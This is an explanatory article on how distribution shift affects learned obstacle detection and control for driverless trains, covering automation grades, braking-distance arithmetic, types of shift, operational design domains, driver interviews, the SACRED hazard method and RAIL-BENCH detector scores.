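# Distribution shift in autonomous rail operation and the safety of learned perception and control

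## Driverless trains, learned perception and distribution shift

Metros have run driverless trains, which have no driver in the cab, for decades, mostly on tracks that the public cannot reach. On most other railway lines, people, cars, animals and fallen trees can end up on the rails, and a driver watches for them. Driverless trains on these lines need software that finds obstacles in camera images and other sensor data, reads the signals beside the line and works out which of several tracks the train is on. Engineers build most of this software with machine learning, in which a training program adjusts the parameters of a model, usually a neural network, until the model's outputs fit a large set of labelled examples.

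A learned model can fail when conditions in service differ from those in its training examples, a difference called distribution shift. Fog, a new camera, an unfamiliar route or an object missing from the training data can cause it. Removing the driver also causes it, because most training recordings come from trains that people drive.

### Grades of Automation, ATO and ATP

Railways grade automation by which jobs staff still do, on a scale called the Grades of Automation (GoA). *ERTMS/ATO Operational Requirements* (2023), a specification from EUG, a group of railways that use the European signalling system, sets out the scale. *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), guidance from the Office of Rail and Road, the British rail regulator, also sets it out.

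| Grade | Who drives | Who watches for obstacles and people | Staff on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoA0 | Driver, on sight | Driver | Driver |
| GoA1 | Driver, with automatic protection | Driver | Driver |
| GoA2 | System, after the driver starts it | Driver | Driver |
| GoA3 | System | System | Attendant, no driver in the cab |
| GoA4 | System | System | None needed |

The step from GoA2 to GoA3 matters most for safety. A GoA2 train accelerates, brakes and stops at platforms by itself, but a driver at the front checks that the track ahead is clear. From GoA3 upwards, a technical system has to prevent collisions with obstacles and people.

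GoA4 means that the train needs no staff on board, but some metros keep attendants on lines that could run unattended, according to *Research* by the Community of Metros, a benchmarking group of metro operators.

Two systems run an automatic train. Automatic train protection (ATP) brakes the train if it is about to exceed its speed limit or the distance it may travel. The standard European version is the European Train Control System (ETCS). Automatic train operation (ATO) drives the train within those limits, controlling traction and braking and stopping at the right spot. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/693* (2026) also lists train protection and automated operation as separate parts of the European rail traffic management system, alongside radio.

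The division lets engineers treat ATO as a system that is not safety-critical. EUG permits ATO to drive only where ETCS guarantees safe movement, and assigns any safety function that ATO needs to ETCS or another safety system. If the ATO software commands too high a speed, ATP overrides it. This works well for controlling speed and keeping trains apart, but ATP cannot detect a car stuck on a level crossing. It acts on the permission received from the trackside, which remains valid even when the car is in the way.

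So neither system currently covers obstacle detection. At GoA2, the driver watches for obstacles. EUG's members have agreed requirements only for GoA1 and GoA2. The specification includes requirements for GoA3 and GoA4 for information, while work continues on automating the rest of the driver's job.

### Why a metro can assume a clear track

Driverless metros have run since the 1970s, but they mostly avoided the perception problem, so main lines still need new technology. Bätz, Klasek and colleagues (2026) explain in *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* that restricted access and platform doors make it safe to assume that nothing is on a metro's track. When Glasgow modernised its subway with the aim of running it unattended, the programme included barriers along the platform edges as well as new trains and signalling.

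An ordinary railway can rarely avoid the problem this way, because it has level crossings, open platforms and, in towns, stretches shared with road traffic. Fencing thousands of kilometres of line would be expensive and would not stop trees from falling onto the track. In *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance*, a paper from a German project on driverless regional trains, Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues (2023) conclude that traditional automation alone cannot deliver GoA4 on unrestricted track. They see machine learning as the most promising route, but acknowledge that it makes safety harder to demonstrate formally.

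Conventional ATP software follows rules that engineers write down and check one by one. A learned detector contains no such rule for "person". Its behaviour is spread over a very large number of parameters, so if it misses a person in a test, nobody can find and correct a faulty line. Developers can retrain it with more examples, but the new model may then err somewhere else. This may be why railways have been cautious. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, by Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues at the train maker Alstom (2026), reports that railways currently apply AI only to functions that are not safety-critical.

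### The tasks that pass from the driver to the model

About 69% of a train driver's tasks involve visual perception, according to *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025), a paper from the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research. Work on learned perception focuses mainly on three of these tasks.

The first is detecting obstacles. Much of the technology comes from cars and transfers only partly to trains. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) gives two reasons: trains need a much longer detection range, and road datasets contain few fallen trees or rocks.

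A driverless train may also have to read lineside signals. Some lines send the permission to proceed to the cab by radio, but many still rely on lights beside the track. A false alarm delays the train, while a missed stop signal can cause the train to run past it, as the simulations in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) illustrate.

The software must identify the train's own track, even though a train cannot steer, because an obstacle matters only if it stands in the space the train will pass through. This means connecting each object to a track, which *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) counts as one of the main differences from obstacle detection on roads. Another train standing ahead is an emergency if it is on the same line but normal if it is on the neighbouring one, and the two cases can look very alike from a few hundred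 metres away on a curve.

Bätz and colleagues add tasks such as recognising vegetation that has grown into the space a train needs and interpreting what passengers on a platform are doing.

### How far ahead the train has to look

Steel wheels on steel rails grip poorly, so trains brake slowly. For a train at speed v that brakes with constant deceleration a, the stopping distance is

d = v² / (2a).

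For example, a train decelerating at 0.9 m/s² from 160 km/h (44.4 m/s) would need 44.4² / 1.8 m, or about 1.1 km, to stop. A car braking at 7 m/s² from the same speed would need about 140 m.

| Speed | Braking distance at 0.9 m/s² | Time to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 69 m | 12 s |
| 100 km/h | 430 m | 31 s |
| 160 km/h | 1,100 m | 49 s |

Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the required detection range grows faster than speed does. The figures also leave out the time before the brakes act. At 160 km/h, every second the software spends confirming a detection adds 44 m to the required range. The Office of Rail and Road therefore wants an unattended train's detection range to increase with its speed, so far as is reasonably practicable.

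Suppose a camera's image spreads 4,000 pixels over a 40-degree view, or 100 pixels per degree. A person 1.8 m tall at 1.1 km fills about 0.09 degrees, or nine pixels of height, and a parallel track 4 m to the side lies about 21 pixels away. The model must decide from these few pixels whether there is a person and on which track. A narrower lens would give more pixels per degree but a smaller field of view. Any haze, vibration or dirt on the lens reduces the already limited information, which is one reason to expect that shifts too mild to matter at 50 m will matter at a kilometre.

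Human drivers do not see that far either. In German field experiments, among the published measurements collected by Tagiew and Balaji, drivers detected a person by day at a median of 240 m, a person in a safety jacket at 400 m and a passenger car at 300 m. At night all three distances fell below 60 m. At the illustrative deceleration above, a train can stop within 240 m from at most about 75 km/h, and within 60 m from at most about 37 km/h. If the driver of a train at 160 km/h brakes immediately on seeing a person 240 m away, the train will still be travelling at roughly 140 km/h when it reaches that person.

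Accident records support this. In a statistical analysis cited by Tagiew and Balaji, which covered one unnamed European region over two years, drivers could avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%) and about 12% across all conditions. The sample is evidently small, and rates may differ in other regions. Still, a detector that reliably covered the full braking distance would do far better than any driver, whereas most of these collisions would still happen with a detector that only matched the driver. Which of the two regulators should require depends on the safety target.

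### Distribution shift and its kinds

Let x be an input, such as a camera image, and y the correct answer, such as "person on this track". The distribution p(x) describes how often each input occurs, and p(y|x) describes how likely each answer is to be correct for a given input. A distribution shift is a change in p(x), p(y|x) or both between the data used in development and the data the model encounters in service.

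Developers usually split one set of recordings into training and test data. Both then share the same p(x) and p(y|x), so a good test score is evidence only about those conditions. Relying on that score in operation assumes that the conditions will stay the same, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review of methods for recognising unfamiliar inputs, calls the closed-world assumption. This assumption fails on open track more or less by definition.

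In covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. For example, when a model trained on daytime images is used at night, the images are darker, but the correct label for a person is still "person". Fog, a different camera and another route have the same effect. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of safety monitors, separates sensor faults from changes in the outside world. A repair or a backup sensor may resolve a sensor fault, but outside changes such as snow or a low sun will come back every year.

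The clean definition has a limit that matters for trains, because training cannot recover what the camera did not record. A better model could find a person in an image taken in thin fog, but in thick fog the image may be entirely grey. The train then needs another sensor or a lower speed.

Semantic shift occurs when kinds of object appear that were absent from the training data. The object detection task in Bätz and colleagues' benchmark has seven categories: train, signal, signal pole, catenary pole (which carries the overhead wire), road vehicle, bicycle and person. A boulder fits none of these, so a model trained only on them will either miss it or report it as something else. Missing it is dangerous, but reporting it as a road vehicle is harmless because the train brakes anyway.

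Papers use the term "semantic shift" inconsistently. Hodge and colleagues also include changes in a category's definition. Ferreira and colleagues call an unknown category "novelty" and reserve "semantic shift" for familiar categories in an unfamiliar form, such as an overturned truck, or pedestrians in winter coats for a detector trained in summer. Anyone comparing results across papers has to check which meaning applies, because a method that can handle pedestrians in winter coats may not help with an unknown category such as boulders.

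Data drift is covariate shift that builds up over time in service. For example, a camera mounting may work loose over months, blurring the images a little more each week, or bushes beside the line may grow until they fill the edge of the picture. These changes are too gradual to notice from one day to the next. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues define the term more broadly, as any significant departure from the training distribution, and consider it feasible to detect with existing methods. They consider responding to it harder, because retraining may also mean revising the approved description of where the system may operate, which is slow and costly.

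Concept drift, by contrast, is a change in p(y|x), the right answer for a given input, and it can occur even if the images stay the same. Suppose a railway's rules require a train to sound its horn when track workers stand beside the line, and a revision then requires it to stop. A model trained under the old rules will now give the wrong output for the same images. A check that compares new images with old ones cannot detect this.

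Learned control, where a model chooses how hard to accelerate or brake, can also fail when the effect of an action changes but the observations look normal. Hodge and colleagues give the example of altered tyre friction in road vehicles, and wet leaves on the rail are the railway equivalent. If the available deceleration halves from 0.9 to 0.45 m/s², the braking distance from 160 km/h doubles to about 2.2 km. EUG already requires ATO to handle a range of adhesion conditions and to use adhesion data sent from the trackside. A control model that learned to brake on dry rail would need similar data, or enough training on slippery rail to recognise it.

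### The operational design domain

No developer can promise that a system will work everywhere, so developers usually define an operational design domain (ODD), which states the routes, speeds, light and weather in which the system should work. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues take their railway definition of the ODD from a 2025 German specification, DIN DKE SPEC 99004. They illustrate the idea with a factory camera that inspects welds. Experts set limits on image brightness and allowed the part to be rotated by up to 30 degrees either way and to sit up to 5 millimetres out of place.

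Describing an open railway line takes many variables. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) uses automatic train operation as the working example for a formal description of operating conditions. The description covers the type of line, the length and curvature of each piece of track, the position and state of every signal, road crossings, weather, and the vehicles that may be present. Many of these variables depend on one another. For example, a high-speed line has no tight curves, and skiers are unlikely in a hot, dry region.

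Hodge and colleagues distinguish the ODD from what the model has learned by describing three regions. The ODD is the part of the world for which developers promise safe operation. The model covers only some of it, because data for the rest were scarce or faulty. The covered part also contains patches where training failed and the model errs.

Suppose a train's ODD permits fog down to 200 m visibility, but the training data contain only a few dozen foggy images. A foggy morning is then within the ODD but outside what the model has learned. A system that checks only the ODD limits will continue operating with no reduction in confidence. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which checks whether inputs resemble the training data, might flag the fog but would miss errors on ordinary-looking images. Ferreira and colleagues similarly point out that how familiar data are does not always indicate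 how safe they are.

### The same detector with more fog

Covariate shift can raise the failure rate of a system without any change to the system. The following numbers are invented for illustration. A detector misses 0.5% of obstacles in clear weather and 10% in fog. In the tests, 2% of the obstacles appeared in fog. The overall miss rate in the tests is therefore

0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 10% = 0.69%.

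The train then goes into service on a line in a river valley, where 20% of the obstacles appear in fog:

0.80 × 0.5% + 0.20 × 10% = 2.4%.

The miss rate is about three and a half times as high because fog is more common. The model is the same and performs exactly as before in each kind of weather. The increase of 1.71 percentage points equals the change in the share of fog (18 percentage points) times the gap between the two miss rates (9.5 points). If the detector did equally well in both conditions, a change in the share of fog would not affect its overall miss rate.

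The shares are of encounters with obstacles, so the share in fog may differ from the share of hours that are foggy. If people cross the line more often when they think no train is coming, or if storms bring down trees, obstacles will be more common in some conditions than in others. Weights based only on weather records would then be wrong.

Wiesbrock works through the same arithmetic with a pet classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another reverses the proportions and measures 86%. At the actual German ratio of about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%. Both testers measured correctly, and both could have reached this figure by weighting their results to match that ratio. Wiesbrock therefore proposes to assign a probability to every combination of conditions in the ODD and to draw test cases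 in those proportions. Common test methods that cover as many combinations as possible with few cases do not use these probabilities, so they do not directly estimate performance in service.

Weighting requires enough test cases in each condition to estimate its miss rate. If 2% of 1,000 test obstacles are in fog, that leaves only 20 foggy cases, with two expected misses. One more miss would raise the estimated miss rate in fog from 10% to 15% and the forecast for the valley from 2.4% to 3.4%. One fewer would lower them to 5% and 1.4%. A tester who expects the share of fog to vary would do better to collect many more foggy cases than their natural share and correct the proportions afterwards.

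The method also assumes that "fog" is one condition with one miss rate. If the valley fog is denser than the fog in the tests, the 10% no longer applies. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing the conditions until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each class, though Wiesbrock concedes that this is hardly possible to do systematically with realistic resources. Wiesbrock still holds that any approximation helps, and rough models did better than none in the experiments. That seems right for weather, where the conditions are known and someone can count them. But it helps little with the boulder, which has no share or miss rate until someone thinks to include it.

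## What changes when the driver leaves: safety analyses and staff interviews

Removing the driver adds distribution shifts beyond those caused by weather, because a recording from a staffed train depends on how the driver drove as well as on what lay along the line. Let p_driver(x) be the distribution of camera images when people drive on a given line, and p_driverless(x) the distribution when software drives there in the same weather. The two match only if the software drives as people do and everyone else, from trespassers to control-room staff, behaves the same way around a driverless train as around a staffed one. Task analyses, delay logs and interviews give good reasons to expect the distributions to differ, but they don't measure by how much.

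### How drivers shape the recordings

A driver who spots someone on the track can only sound the horn and brake, as Tagiew (2023) points out in *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric*, a proposal for scoring obstacle detectors. Both reactions affect what the camera records next. Tagiew considers a car standing on the track ahead of a train travelling at 130 km/h that can brake at 1 m/s². Someone in the car can hear the horn from about 350 m. If the train sounds its horn and starts braking at that distance, Tagiew's formula gives the person about 11.5 seconds to get out.

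A person on foot can step aside in less time than that, so recordings from staffed trains should contain few images of an unwarned person at short range, except where the driver noticed too late. A driverless train gives no warning if its detector misses the person, so it is more likely to come within short range of people who have not moved.

Drivers also affect what later trains record. *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) analyses drivers' tasks on the Iron Ore Line in northern Sweden. A driver who meets a dangerous obstacle there must brake immediately and report its position. The control centre then stops other traffic, so only the first train records the obstacle.

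These reactions are real, but their effect on training data is inferred and may be small. By the accident figures that Tagiew and Balaji cite, if drivers had avoided no collisions, there would have been only about 1.13 times as many overall and 1.4 times as many in good visibility. Obstacle data must therefore be scarce mostly because obstacles are rare with or without a driver. Hodge and colleagues add that some data are too dangerous to collect. The collision figures may still understate drivers' influence because they leave out encounters that never came close to a collision, such as those where the driver slowed down early.

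If a model also drives the train, its own errors can lead to further situations that no driver has recorded.

### Speed, spacing and timetables

Drivers on the Iron Ore Line accelerate to the top of a band around the permitted speed, coast down to the bottom of it and accelerate again. They also adjust their speed to make up small delays, and brake earlier when crushed leaves make the rails slippery. ATO follows a computed speed profile instead. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, expect driverless operation to bring more uniform driving, more trains on existing tracks and services that follow demand more closely.

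These are expected benefits, and their effect on the images is again an inference. On a double-track line where trains run every ten minutes in each direction, all at the same speed, a train meets an oncoming train every five minutes. If the railway doubles the service, this happens every two and a half minutes. Each oncoming train is a large object on the neighbouring track that the detector must not treat as an obstacle, and it hides whatever is behind it. Training data collected under the old timetable would contain half as many of these images per hour. Closer spacing in the same direction matters less, since trains five minutes apart at 100 km/h are still more than 8 km from each other. Services that follow demand might also run later in the evening, which would increase the share of dark images.

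Some of this shift can occur while a driver is still on board. A GoA2 train already runs under ATO, so its recordings have the software's speed profile, unlike recordings from GoA1 trains. Developers who can choose would do better to record on GoA2 trains.

Spacing also depends on the staff who control traffic. Dressler and colleagues ran a simulation in the Netherlands in which drivers, traffic controllers and network controllers worked with ATO at GoA2. The controllers' workload increased because the information from ATO did not fit their existing tools and procedures. They might therefore manage driverless trains differently, but the simulation did not go beyond GoA2.

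### Tasks that leave with the driver

Much of a driver's work has little to do with controlling speed. In *Challenges with Driverless and Unattended Train Operations*, Jansson (2023) used Swedish delay logs to sort what drivers do in unplanned events into six tasks: detect, report, inspect, adjust, manage passengers and respond to train orders. Detecting abnormalities was the most common.

*The use of human senses by train drivers to detect abnormalities*, which draws on dispatchers' written descriptions of disruptions, found that drivers rely most on sight but also use hearing, touch and smell. For example, a driver may feel a cracked rail as a jolt. Tagiew lists faults outside the train that call for emergency braking, including buckled rails, a damaged overhead wire and a load slipping on a passing train. A detector trained only to find people and vehicles would miss all of these.

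Logs are good evidence that drivers do this work, because staff wrote them for other purposes. They are weaker evidence of how often drivers do it, because a driver who deals with a problem without causing a delay may leave no entry. The amount of work varies between services. Jansson found that freight trains were ten times as likely as passenger trains to set off trackside alarms, and that alarms were more frequent in colder regions in winter.

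The effect of losing these tasks on a model's inputs is an inference, but the mechanism is fairly clear. Drivers' reports help keep the line in the condition shown in the training images. Suppose 20 trains a day pass a broken branch hanging beside the track, and the railway removes it within a day of the first driver's report. About 20 trains record the branch. If the railway instead finds it at a weekly inspection, the branch hangs there for another three and a half days on average and about 70 more trains pass it, so a rare image becomes fairly common. On-board software could make such reports, but only if someone has designed it to detect broken branches that do not yet block the track.

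The driver also acts on information that the camera does not record. For example, a signaller, who sets routes for trains from a control centre, may radio that cattle are loose near the line, and the driver then slows down on a track that looks clear. Let x be the image, z whatever else the driver knows and y the right action. The recording contains x and the driver's action but not z, so a model that learns to drive from it is trained on examples of slow running with no visible reason. If driverless trains receive such warnings in another form, or not at all, p(y|x) can change. This matters more for models that choose actions than for those that only detect objects.

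Sometimes the right action changes because no driver is there to do the work. Drivers on the Iron Ore Line get out to clear snow and ice from blocked switches. An unattended train has to wait for someone to arrive, so a recording of what the driver did is a poor guide to what the train should do.

Even closed metros rely on some of this work. *Hidden roles of the train driver* (2011) reports three linked studies of the Helsinki metro, done when the city planned to automate it fully by 2014. Drivers there anticipated and interpreted events around the train and connected other people in the system with one another. According to the paper, automation could reduce service quality and raise safety issues if planners overlook these roles. Other metros have run without drivers for decades, so planners can evidently replace the roles when the track is closed. The Office of Rail and Road asks planners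 of unattended railways to consider other ways of doing what a driver's presence does indirectly, such as on-train detection systems or cameras at critical locations.

Niels Brandenburger of the German Aerospace Center, in an article for the European Union Agency for Railways (2022), expects automation to handle the first 70 to 80% of the task well. Brandenburger still sees a need for human judgement and communication in the rest, which includes hard-to-diagnose faults, severe weather and football fans forcing doors open. The percentages come from an analogy with how projects usually go, so they don't estimate how often a driverless train would need help. Brandenburger proposes that the train detect when it has reached its limits and call a remote operator. That would restore some of what the driver did, if the train detects that the situation is unusual.

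### Interviews with railway staff

Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025) interviewed railway staff for *Insights from Railway Professionals* because logs and task descriptions miss knowledge that nobody has written down. They recruited eight people through ASLEF, the British train drivers' union. Three were current or retired drivers with 2 to 50 years of experience, two had both driven trains and designed routes, and three worked in driver training or union safety. The interviews were held over Zoom and lasted 45 to 75 minutes. They started with general questions about three assumptions common in research on driverless trains, and ended with a request that each participant define railway safety in a phrase.

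All participants saw driving a train as fundamentally different from driving a car, which challenged the first assumption, that automation developed for cars transfers to trains. Two of them explained that a car driver can react to signals as they appear, but a train driver has to know kilometres in advance where the signals and level crossings are and how fast to enter the next station. A driver's first route typically takes 13 to 18 months to learn, and an additional route takes weeks or months of riding in the cab, followed by an exam. Participants still welcomed assistance, such as displays that help drivers read signs and signals. Hunter and colleagues conclude that technology from cars is useful but needs adapting.

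Participants mostly rejected the second assumption, that the railway is ready for autonomy. They described the cab as one part of a larger system, although drivers differed widely in how much control they said they hand over to signallers. One union safety worker, thinking of the 2020 derailment near Stonehaven in Scotland, worried about old embankments that trains cross every day. In that accident, the train ran onto debris from old earthworks whose drainage did not match its design. Hunter and colleagues think nobody in the cab could practically have detected the debris early enough. If so, a better obstacle detector on the train would not have helped much either.

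The third assumption was that the railway can properly quantify safety. Drivers and route designers considered an existing line safe if it had run for a long time with few casualties, and a new line safe if it followed guidelines that the industry revises after each incident. Training staff and union safety staff tended more to describe safety as something to strive for than something to achieve. Neither view lets a regulator quantify the safety of a driverless train, which has no accident record yet. An existing line's record is a limited substitute because drivers helped to produce it.

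The study is more persuasive about what drivers know than about what automation can do. It interviewed only eight people, recruited through a drivers' union, who have an interest in keeping drivers, and the paper does not describe how the researchers coded the answers. Participants generally believed that London's Docklands Light Railway was fully automated, though Transport for London does not class it as GoA4. Still, the finding about route knowledge rests on training times and exams, which are matters of fact rather than opinions about automation. It suggests that images from the cab leave out much of what a driver uses.

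### SACRED: finding hazards before the train exists

The interviews are part of a larger method called SACRED, short for Safe Autonomy of Complex Railway Environments within a Digital Space. In *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems*, Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024) describe the method, which they designed for trains that are still only a concept. Their motivating case is a hypothetical GoA4 version of the Berlin S-Bahn, a suburban railway, with cameras at the front of the train. They argue that a good average score can hide rare situations in which a model consistently performs badly, so analysts should look for those situations directly.

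SACRED has seven steps:

1. Concept assurance: analysts turn the idea into concrete variables, choose a critical scenario and build an operational domain model, which lists the hazards any train would meet in that environment.
2. Hazard identification: they look for hazards in the environment and in the history of earlier systems. They label each one physical (its effect in the real world) or digital (its representation in the computer) and rank its components with established hazard analysis techniques.
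3. Requirements capture: they check the hazards with the people who operate the system today, for example by interviewing drivers or reading incident reports, and work out the best response to each.
4. Hazard classification: they reassess how critical each hazard is. If step 3 has revealed new ones, they update the domain model and repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. Failure management: they plan what the system should do about critical hazards, including those it fails to detect, and how to record and learn from failures.
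6. Design assurance: they compare the system they have described with available technology, and build or buy the software it needs.
7. Safe operating concept: they write down the conditions under which the system can operate safely, and revise them as new information arrives.

Suppose the analysts consider someone crossing the track at a station in low sun. The physical hazard is that the train hits the person. The digital hazard is that glare washes out the image and the detector misses the person. In step 3, drivers might add that people at this station mostly cross just after a train on the other track has left, and that the train hides them until then. The analysts would add this to the domain model and return to step 2. A random sample of recordings might contain no such case, so the interview could identify a condition missing from the training data.

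The example is invented because the paper does not include a worked one. Hunter and colleagues present the paper as an introduction and leave a full account of the physical and digital categories to future work. The interview study supplies some material for step 3, but not a ranked list of hazards for the S-Bahn. SACRED is a reasonable plan for finding where data and service differ, but there is no evidence yet that it finds more than other hazard analyses do.

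### Ageing sensors and new signals

In *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*, Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues set out the view of their employer, EPSF, the French rail safety authority. They expect that a trained model may lose accuracy over time for two reasons. The sensor data may change because a sensor ages, a replacement has a different sensitivity, or the windscreen in front of a camera has a different tint. The world outside may also change beyond what the model can generalise to, for example when the railway introduces a new housing for its signal lights.

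Both changes are easy to underestimate. A different tint changes the colour balance of every image, including the colours of the signal lamps, and on many lines signals convey their instructions by colour. A new housing may leave the lamps looking the same, but a model could have learned to find signals partly by the outline of the housing, and might then miss a new signal that any driver would recognise. Drivers also get advance notice. Those on the Iron Ore Line, for example, review the latest route information before they depart.

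Windscreens and signals change on staffed railways too, but when the driver leaves, the train loses the person who would have compensated for those changes without thinking. Boucault and colleagues give their examples as possibilities and report no train that failed because of such changes. The changes will almost certainly happen during a train's working life, but it is unknown how much they would reduce a model's accuracy, and the effect probably differs between models.

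Railways have an advantage here because they plan many of these changes. A depot knows when it will fit a new type of windscreen, so developers can test the model with it first. Gradual ageing happens on no set date, which is why EPSF also wants monitoring in service.

### How much does the railway change?

Researchers' descriptions of the railway's stability seem to conflict. Another paper from Hunter's group, *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025), calls the railway "a well-structured and repeatable environment" in contrast to the open road. The infrastructure along a line stays the same, apart from "adjustments such as weather, lighting, or incidental obstacles". The paper therefore recommends analysing safety route by route, much as drivers learn each route separately.

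Zeller and Schnitzer of Siemens leave concept drift out of their example safety argument for a driverless regional train. They reason that obstacles will not change significantly over time, since "a human will not evolve during the lifetime of a regional train". Boucault and colleagues, however, expect the real environment to evolve.

The claims are mostly about different things. *Milestone Determination* is about where the tracks, signals and stations are. Zeller and Schnitzer consider whether a person on the track will still count as an obstacle in 30 years, which is a question about p(y|x). The EPSF examples concern p(x), because a green light in a new housing looks different but still means the train may proceed. Zeller and Schnitzer agree with EPSF that p(x) can change. They describe the railway as an open world that is "prone to changes during its lifecycle", and they keep data drift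 as an open concern, for which their project had not yet applied a method.

The exceptions in *Milestone Determination*, which include weather, lighting and incidental obstacles, are also broad. Weather and lighting account for much of covariate shift, since they can change the images of a route every hour even when its layout stays exactly the same. Incidental obstacles include objects that no training set contains, such as a particular boulder.

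In the paper's own experiment, the researchers recorded 25 runs on one simulated route into Newcastle and compared two simple statistical models that predict the next power or brake command. One model weighted all information equally, while the other used weights that a railway professional had chosen for each phase of the journey, such as a higher weight for the speed limit when cruising. With the chosen weights, accuracy in the cruising phase increased from 65–75% to about 80%, and to about 90% when the model also received the previous command. This is some evidence that knowledge of the route and the phase of the journey helps. But the experiment used a single route, and it did not test whether routes are stable or what happens when a signal or a station has changed.

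Disagreement remains over the time scale. A line can fairly be called "fixed" over a few months, but over the decades that a train is in service, the railway will replace signals, rebuild platforms and perhaps move a crossing. Analysis by route is still useful, but someone has to repeat it after each change, and the work grows with the number of routes.

Zeller and Schnitzer's argument for leaving out concept drift is sound for obstacle detection, but leaving it out would be a mistake for the train's whole driving behaviour. Strictly speaking, human evolution is not relevant to concept drift, since a change in how people look, say because they now ride electric scooters, would be covariate shift. Concept drift would come from new rules, and railways do change their rules. The route designers in the interview study described investigations after an incident that led to a series of small adjustments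 to the rules. Such adjustments could make the software that decides when to brake or sound the horn outdated, even if the detector stayed correct.

### Why these methods cannot measure the shift

As the fog example showed, the effect of a shift depends partly on how much the detector's miss rate differs between conditions. Staff can often name a condition that will become more common, and a timetable may be enough to estimate its frequency. Interviews cannot provide the difference in miss rates, however, because it is a property of the model.

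To return to the oncoming trains with invented numbers, suppose the share of obstacles that appear beside a passing train rises from 5% to 10%, and the detector misses 1% of obstacles elsewhere. If it misses 3% beside a passing train, its overall miss rate rises from 1.1% to 1.2%, which hardly matters. If it misses 40% there, the overall rate rises from about 3% to 4.9%. A driver could describe the situation perfectly and still be unable to tell which case applies.

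Measuring the driver's contribution is difficult for a similar reason. Tagiew and Balaji published 711 reaction measurements from 43 qualified drivers in two simulators. The drivers sounded the horn when they saw an orange or brown cube, and knew that they would not hit it and did not have to brake. On one route they met eight cubes in about 31 km, or one every three to four minutes. A driver in service may go for months without meeting an obstacle, so reactions in the simulator are probably faster than on a quiet night shift. The human benchmark for driverless trains is therefore also affected by distribution shift, and Tagiew and Balaji acknowledge that obstacles are rarer in reality. The cleaned data also do not include how many cubes the drivers missed.

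Zeller and Schnitzer propose field tests, on test tracks or in shadow mode, where the software runs on a train in normal service without controlling it. Shadow mode would expose a detector to real weather, ageing cameras and new signals, and would give its miss rates, at least in common conditions. But a person still drives the train, sounds the horn, talks to the signaller and reports broken branches, so the test would not cover the shifts that begin when the driver leaves.

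## Tests of rail perception outside its training data

Only tests on images can show how much worse a model does in unfamiliar conditions. Researchers run these tests on benchmarks, which are sets of labelled images with fixed scoring rules. Most published results for railways compare a detector before and after training on rail images. Few show how a detector trained on one set of rail images does on images from another line, camera or season, although this is closer to what happens in service.

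### How benchmarks score a detector

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds, gives the object's category and attaches a confidence score. Testers compare each box with the annotators' box by calculating the intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (area where the two boxes overlap) / (total area the two boxes cover).

Under AP@50, a detection is correct if the category matches and the IoU is at least 0.5. Testers gradually lower the minimum confidence, calculating precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects that the detector found) at each step. For example, if a detector reports 50 people in images that show 80, and 40 of those detections are correct, its precision is 80% and its recall is 50%. Average precision (AP) is the precision averaged over all levels of recall, on a scale from 0 to 100.

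An AP@50 of 70 therefore does not mean that the detector finds 70% of people. It also does not give the chance of missing a person on the track, because the camera takes many pictures of the same person as the train approaches. Missing the person in one picture may be harmless if the detector finds them in others.

AP can be too strict at long range. Suppose a distant person fills a box nine pixels tall and three wide. If the detector's box is the same size but sits one pixel to the side, the overlap is 18 pixels and the two boxes together cover 36, so the IoU is 0.5. If the detector's box is off by one more pixel, the detection counts as an error, even though the train should brake in both cases.

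### RAIL-BENCH before and after rail training

Bätz and colleagues selected the 2,500 images in RAIL-BENCH's main dataset by hand from two public datasets, unpublished recordings and YouTube videos. They use 1,500 images for training, 500 for tuning and 500 for testing, with no geographic overlap between the three sets. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so with a random split, a model could score well on a station because it had trained on a picture taken a few metres further back.

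The tests covered three detectors. YOLOv8L-World, which searches for objects that match a text description, was tested only without rail training. DINO-DETR and YOLO11L had already been trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The table gives their AP@50 on the test images before and after further training on RAIL-BENCH.

| Category | DINO-DETR before | DINO-DETR after | YOLO11L before | YOLO11L after |
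|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 54.5 | 71.2 | 45.4 | 58.7 |
| Train | 34.7 | 48.4 | 35.8 | 43.9 |
| Road vehicle | 31.5 | 45.5 | 26.9 | 32.0 |
| Bicycle | 11.2 | 15.3 | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| Signal | 14.9 | 35.1 | 9.1 | 26.7 |
| Signal pole | 0.0 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 19.7 |
| Catenary pole | 0.0 | 51.7 | 0.0 | 39.9 |

The result for persons is the best evidence of covariate shift here. COCO contains many people, and "person" means much the same in both datasets, yet DINO-DETR gained 16.7 points from only 1,500 rail images. Bätz and colleagues think this is probably because people and vehicles look different in rail scenes than in ordinary photographs.

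The geographical split prevents the benchmark from overstating performance, but these scores do not measure how much a rail-trained detector loses when it moves to a new place. Measuring that loss would require a second score, on unseen images from the places it trained on.

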